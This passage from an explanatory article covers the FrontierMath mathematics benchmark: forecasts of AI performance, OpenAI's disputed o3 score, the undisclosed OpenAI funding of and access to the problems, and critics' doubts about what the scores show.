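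Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, connected the benchmark with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy and do well at what people find hard. The Decoder quotes him as saying that models can solve complex closed problems when someone serves them the description "neatly on a platter", but struggle to string together long stretches of work on their own. He said this was why "you wouldn't hire them over a person for the most menial jobs", and he wanted new tests of "all the 'easy' stuff that is secretly hard". FrontierMath can't test this idea, because it has no easy tasks and its problems are, if anything, the closed, neatly described kind that Karpathy expected models to handle best.

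Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Science that AI was "a long way away" from being able to answer the questions, but said he had been wrong before. If a system could ace the set, he said, "then it's game over for mathematicians". Glazer expected machines to master the test within his lifetime. His one comfort was that there would be an objective way to judge predictions that mathematicians would become obsolete. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University saw AI as a tool that would let people ask harder questions, while Maia Fraser of the University of Ottawa worried that only elite institutions could afford it.

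Models have since come close to acing the set, far sooner than Buzzard or Glazer seemed to expect. But the game isn't over in the sense Buzzard probably meant, because the model with the best Tier 4 score proved only two of 68 open Erdős problems in its official run.

Forecasters judged the timing better. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, the probability in the market *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?* was 62 percent soon after the launch and 58 percent in July 2025. The market's terms allow any fully automated method and unlimited computing, but exclude obvious cheating such as training on the test. Claude Fable 5's 87 percent on version 2 appears to meet them, about eighteen months before the deadline.

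The forecasting site Metaculus asked the same question with an earlier deadline: *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* It resolved to No. One reason listed there for doubting a high score was "error rate is probably 10%". The real rate was much higher, so no model may have been able to score 85 percent on version 1.

### How did o3 change the picture?

On 20 December 2024, six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2 percent of FrontierMath. David Matolcsi, the former IMO medallist who later found the faulty sample problem, was "really freaked out". The next day he asked Glazer what he thought. Glazer was also shocked, and expected o3 to "crush the IMO" and easily win a gold medal.

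Scoring 25 percent on FrontierMath was not necessarily a harder test than the IMO, though that prediction treated it as one. A user called bruce on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed to a post in which Glazer had noted that only some of the problems were at the frontier of mathematics, while others were about as hard as the IMO. Tier 1 made up a quarter of the November 2024 version, so a model could have scored 25 percent by solving every Tier 1 problem and no others. The overall score alone couldn't rule this out.

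The 2 percent and 25 percent scores also came from different tests. Epoch AI ran the first, and OpenAI ran the second with its own scaffold and computing budget. Glazer later pointed out that the announcements of o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini each contained two very different scores, one of 10 percent or less and one of 25 percent or more. Epoch AI did not know what explained the higher scores. Glazer's guesses included huge amounts of computing and majority voting, in which a model attempts a problem many times and submits its most common answer. A score close to 10 percent would still have been a large advance on 2 percent, but much less startling than 25 percent.

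Epoch AI ran its own test of o3 when OpenAI released the model in April 2025. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that the result fell short of the December figure of 25 percent. Epoch AI again suggested differences in set-up, as it had for o3-mini, and added that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI's test used 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another AI benchmark and had tested o3 before its release, said that the public model was a different one, tuned for use in products, and that every released version used less computing than the one it had tested. The December figure may well have been accurate, then, but for a system that the public could not use.

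### Who paid for the problems, and who could see them?

The first version of the paper dates from 7 November, but Epoch AI did not acknowledge OpenAI's support until the fifth, on the day of the o3 announcement. Epoch thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" but did not say who owned the problems or could read them. The acknowledgement attracted little attention until January 2025, when a user of the discussion site LessWrong complained in a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many contributors had never heard of the connection. The user at first guessed that Epoch had added the acknowledgement after the o3 presentation, then checked the times and found that Epoch had added it about seven hours before.

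According to the post, contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements, and most believed that the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch AI would run the test. The press had given the public the same impression, although an AI company owned the questions. The post quotes Ars Technica, which wrote in November that the questions "remain unpublished so that AI companies can't train against it".

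Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director and a co-author of the November announcement, replied under the post that Epoch AI had made a mistake. He wrote that its contract had prevented it from revealing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to much of the data, and that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, and it had not named the lab.

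By 24 January Epoch AI had published the main terms:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could read the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50 problems.
- Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers with anyone else.
- Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role publicly. It had asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

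The same statement weakened Besiroglu's defence with an admission that the contract had never stopped Epoch AI from telling contributors that some AI company was paying. Some commenters suspected that Epoch AI had kept quiet because mathematicians might refuse to take part. The post's author thought poor coordination was also possible, since the staff who recruited the mathematicians may not have been the ones who dealt with OpenAI. The exchange doesn't settle which explanation is right. Either way, contributors lost the chance to decide whether they wanted to work for OpenAI, and at what price. The post's author noted that many people accept lower pay from a non-profit than from a company.

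The size of OpenAI's payment is unclear. One commenter used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The commenter assumed about 1,000 problems, more than three times as many as OpenAI commissioned.

### Did OpenAI's access undermine the o3 score?

Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". Marcus accused OpenAI of trying to look closer to human-level AI than it was, and wanted it to disclose whether it had trained on the problems directly or indirectly. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, wrote that OpenAI had secretly paid for the benchmark and received privileged access in return. He said many people found the 25 percent claim "literally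 unbelievable".

Besiroglu answered that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems. The agreement was only verbal, and commenters urged Epoch AI to get it in writing. One offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. A FrontierMath contributor doubted that a written promise would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it, and because developers often train on test data without noticing. Someone replied that breaking a written promise would at least carry more legal risk if a whistleblower came forward.

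A ban on training would also leave a large gap, because a developer that holds the test could still run it on many small experimental models, or on successive versions of one model, and keep whichever changes raise the score. The problems would then help shape the finished model without entering the training data. A company that must send its final model to an outside tester gets one score and can't do this nearly as often. Several commenters thought using the test to guide development mattered more than training on it, and one of them argued that good, difficult tests are much scarcer than training problems.

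OpenAI's Nat McAleese denied both kinds of use. In remarks that bruce reproduced, McAleese said that OpenAI had downloaded FrontierMath long after fixing o3's training data, and had looked at o3's scores only after choosing the version to announce. Outsiders could not verify this, but it was plausible because Epoch AI's project began around September 2024, which left little time for the problems to influence a model announced in December. That reasoning does not apply to later models, although Epoch AI found no statistically significant advantage for GPT-5.4 Pro on the problems OpenAI could see.

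The holdout set was supposed to provide a better check. Besiroglu replied that it "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", which sounded as if it already existed. By 19 January Glazer had clarified that it did not yet exist. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Glazer believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested o3 on the new problems.

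The plan also had a weakness, because OpenAI would receive the statements of the 50 problems. A company determined to cheat could hire mathematicians to solve them. Withholding the solutions makes that slow, expensive and probably hard to keep secret, but not impossible.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they started work. It now discloses both on its results page for version 2.

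### What could an outsider learn from a score?

Matolcsi argued in March 2025 that the public would have learned very little from OpenAI's numbers even if everyone had trusted them. His main example was o3-mini. When OpenAI released the model on 31 January, it gave provisional figures of over 32 percent on FrontierMath at the first attempt and over 28 percent on Tier 3, using Python and the highest reasoning setting (OpenAI, 2025).

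Unlike o3 at that time, o3-mini was publicly available, so Matolcsi could try it on problems he knew. He mostly used problems from KöMaL, a proof-based Hungarian competition for school students. The model did about as well as the best Hungarian student in eighth grade, and somewhat worse than Matolcsi had done in ninth grade. As far as he knew, it could not solve any recent IMO problem.

One of the KöMaL problems is whether a grasshopper can jump among the positive whole numbers so that it lands on each number exactly once and makes a jump of each positive whole-number length exactly once. It can, by repeating a cycle of four jumps. It leaps to a distant number, jumps from there to the smallest number it has missed, leaps far away again, and then makes a jump of the smallest length it hasn't used. If the distant numbers are always large enough, no number or length repeats, and all of them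 are eventually used. Matolcsi asked o3-mini repeatedly, and it was wrong every time. A FrontierMath contributor who read his post called the problem easy and very standard, and took the failure as a sign of how hard it is to predict what a model can solve.

Matolcsi considered two explanations for the contrast with the 32 percent. OpenAI might have got better results from the model than he could in an ordinary chat window, and Epoch AI's own score of 11 percent for o3-mini supported this. But he thought the kind of problem mattered more. o3-mini scored 83.6 percent on the AIME, an American contest with whole-number answers. Matolcsi thought that the main idea in an AIME problem is nearly always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar ones, and that the difficulty is calculating quickly and correctly. He had helped to choose problems for contests with numerical answers and had found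 it surprisingly hard to make them creative. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems had the same weakness, despite the care taken over them.

OpenAI's figures for the different tiers seemed to support him, since o3-mini did almost as well on Tier 3 as on the whole set. If a model succeeds about equally often on olympiad-level and research-level problems, the tiers are a poor measure of how difficult the problems are for it. In Epoch AI's tests, however, o3-mini on a medium reasoning setting did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3.

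OpenAI and Epoch AI used different problem sets, but the mix of tiers explains very little of the gap between 32 and 11 percent. If OpenAI used the November version, a quarter of its problems were from Tier 3. A model that solved 28 percent of those and 32 percent overall must have solved about 33 percent of the rest. If 40 percent of the problems were from Tier 3, as in Epoch AI's later set, its overall score would fall only to about 31 percent.

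Matolcsi then asked what he should conclude if the next model scored 60 percent. The model might have improved from eighth-grade to ninth-grade level at writing proofs. Or o3-mini might already have solved all the unexpectedly simple problems, and the new model would be doing something close to research. He could not tell which without seeing the problems, and the public samples helped little because most required specialised knowledge he lacked. He thought the benchmark could still rank models against each other, but found it "kind of sad" if the AI safety community got nothing more from it than a contest among companies.

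Buzzard had similar doubts about numerical answers. In a discussion on 1 April 2025, preserved in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), he said the answers he had seen language models give to problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, were "abysmal". He also agreed with the mathematician Daniel Litt that models sometimes get hard numerical questions right because guessing an answer can be much easier than proving it. Litt had written problems for FrontierMath but, by his own account, had not fully absorbed the guessproof rule, so his problems may have been easier to guess than most. Buzzard preferred to have a trusted program, such as Lean, check the model's proofs.

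Glazer replied to Matolcsi that the version of o3-mini that scored 32 percent had reasoned for far longer than the public version could. Epoch AI was "pretty sure there is no publicly accessible way to get that level of performance". Matolcsi had therefore been testing a weaker system than the one OpenAI had scored. He agreed that this changed the picture, but he still didn't know what to expect of the stronger system and said he would rather see its results on the IMO. Glazer's answer explains much of the puzzle about o3-mini, but it also gives outsiders another reason to doubt their own interpretation of a score, since they could examine neither the problems nor the system that had solved them.

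Glazer and Matolcsi largely agreed about secrecy. Glazer conceded that it made the models' improvement "less legible to the public". To compensate, Epoch AI planned to publish the problem authors' comments on o3-mini's reasoning and to hold the competition for humans that later took place at MIT. For future projects, Glazer suggested collecting perhaps 30 new problems a month, testing every model on them immediately and then publishing them. Matolcsi liked the idea but wanted the problems to require proofs. School competitions already produce such problems regularly, experienced graders can mark a one-page solution, and the students' results show how hard each problem is.

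FrontierMath could not easily move to such a system because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems. Epoch AI has made twelve of them public so far.
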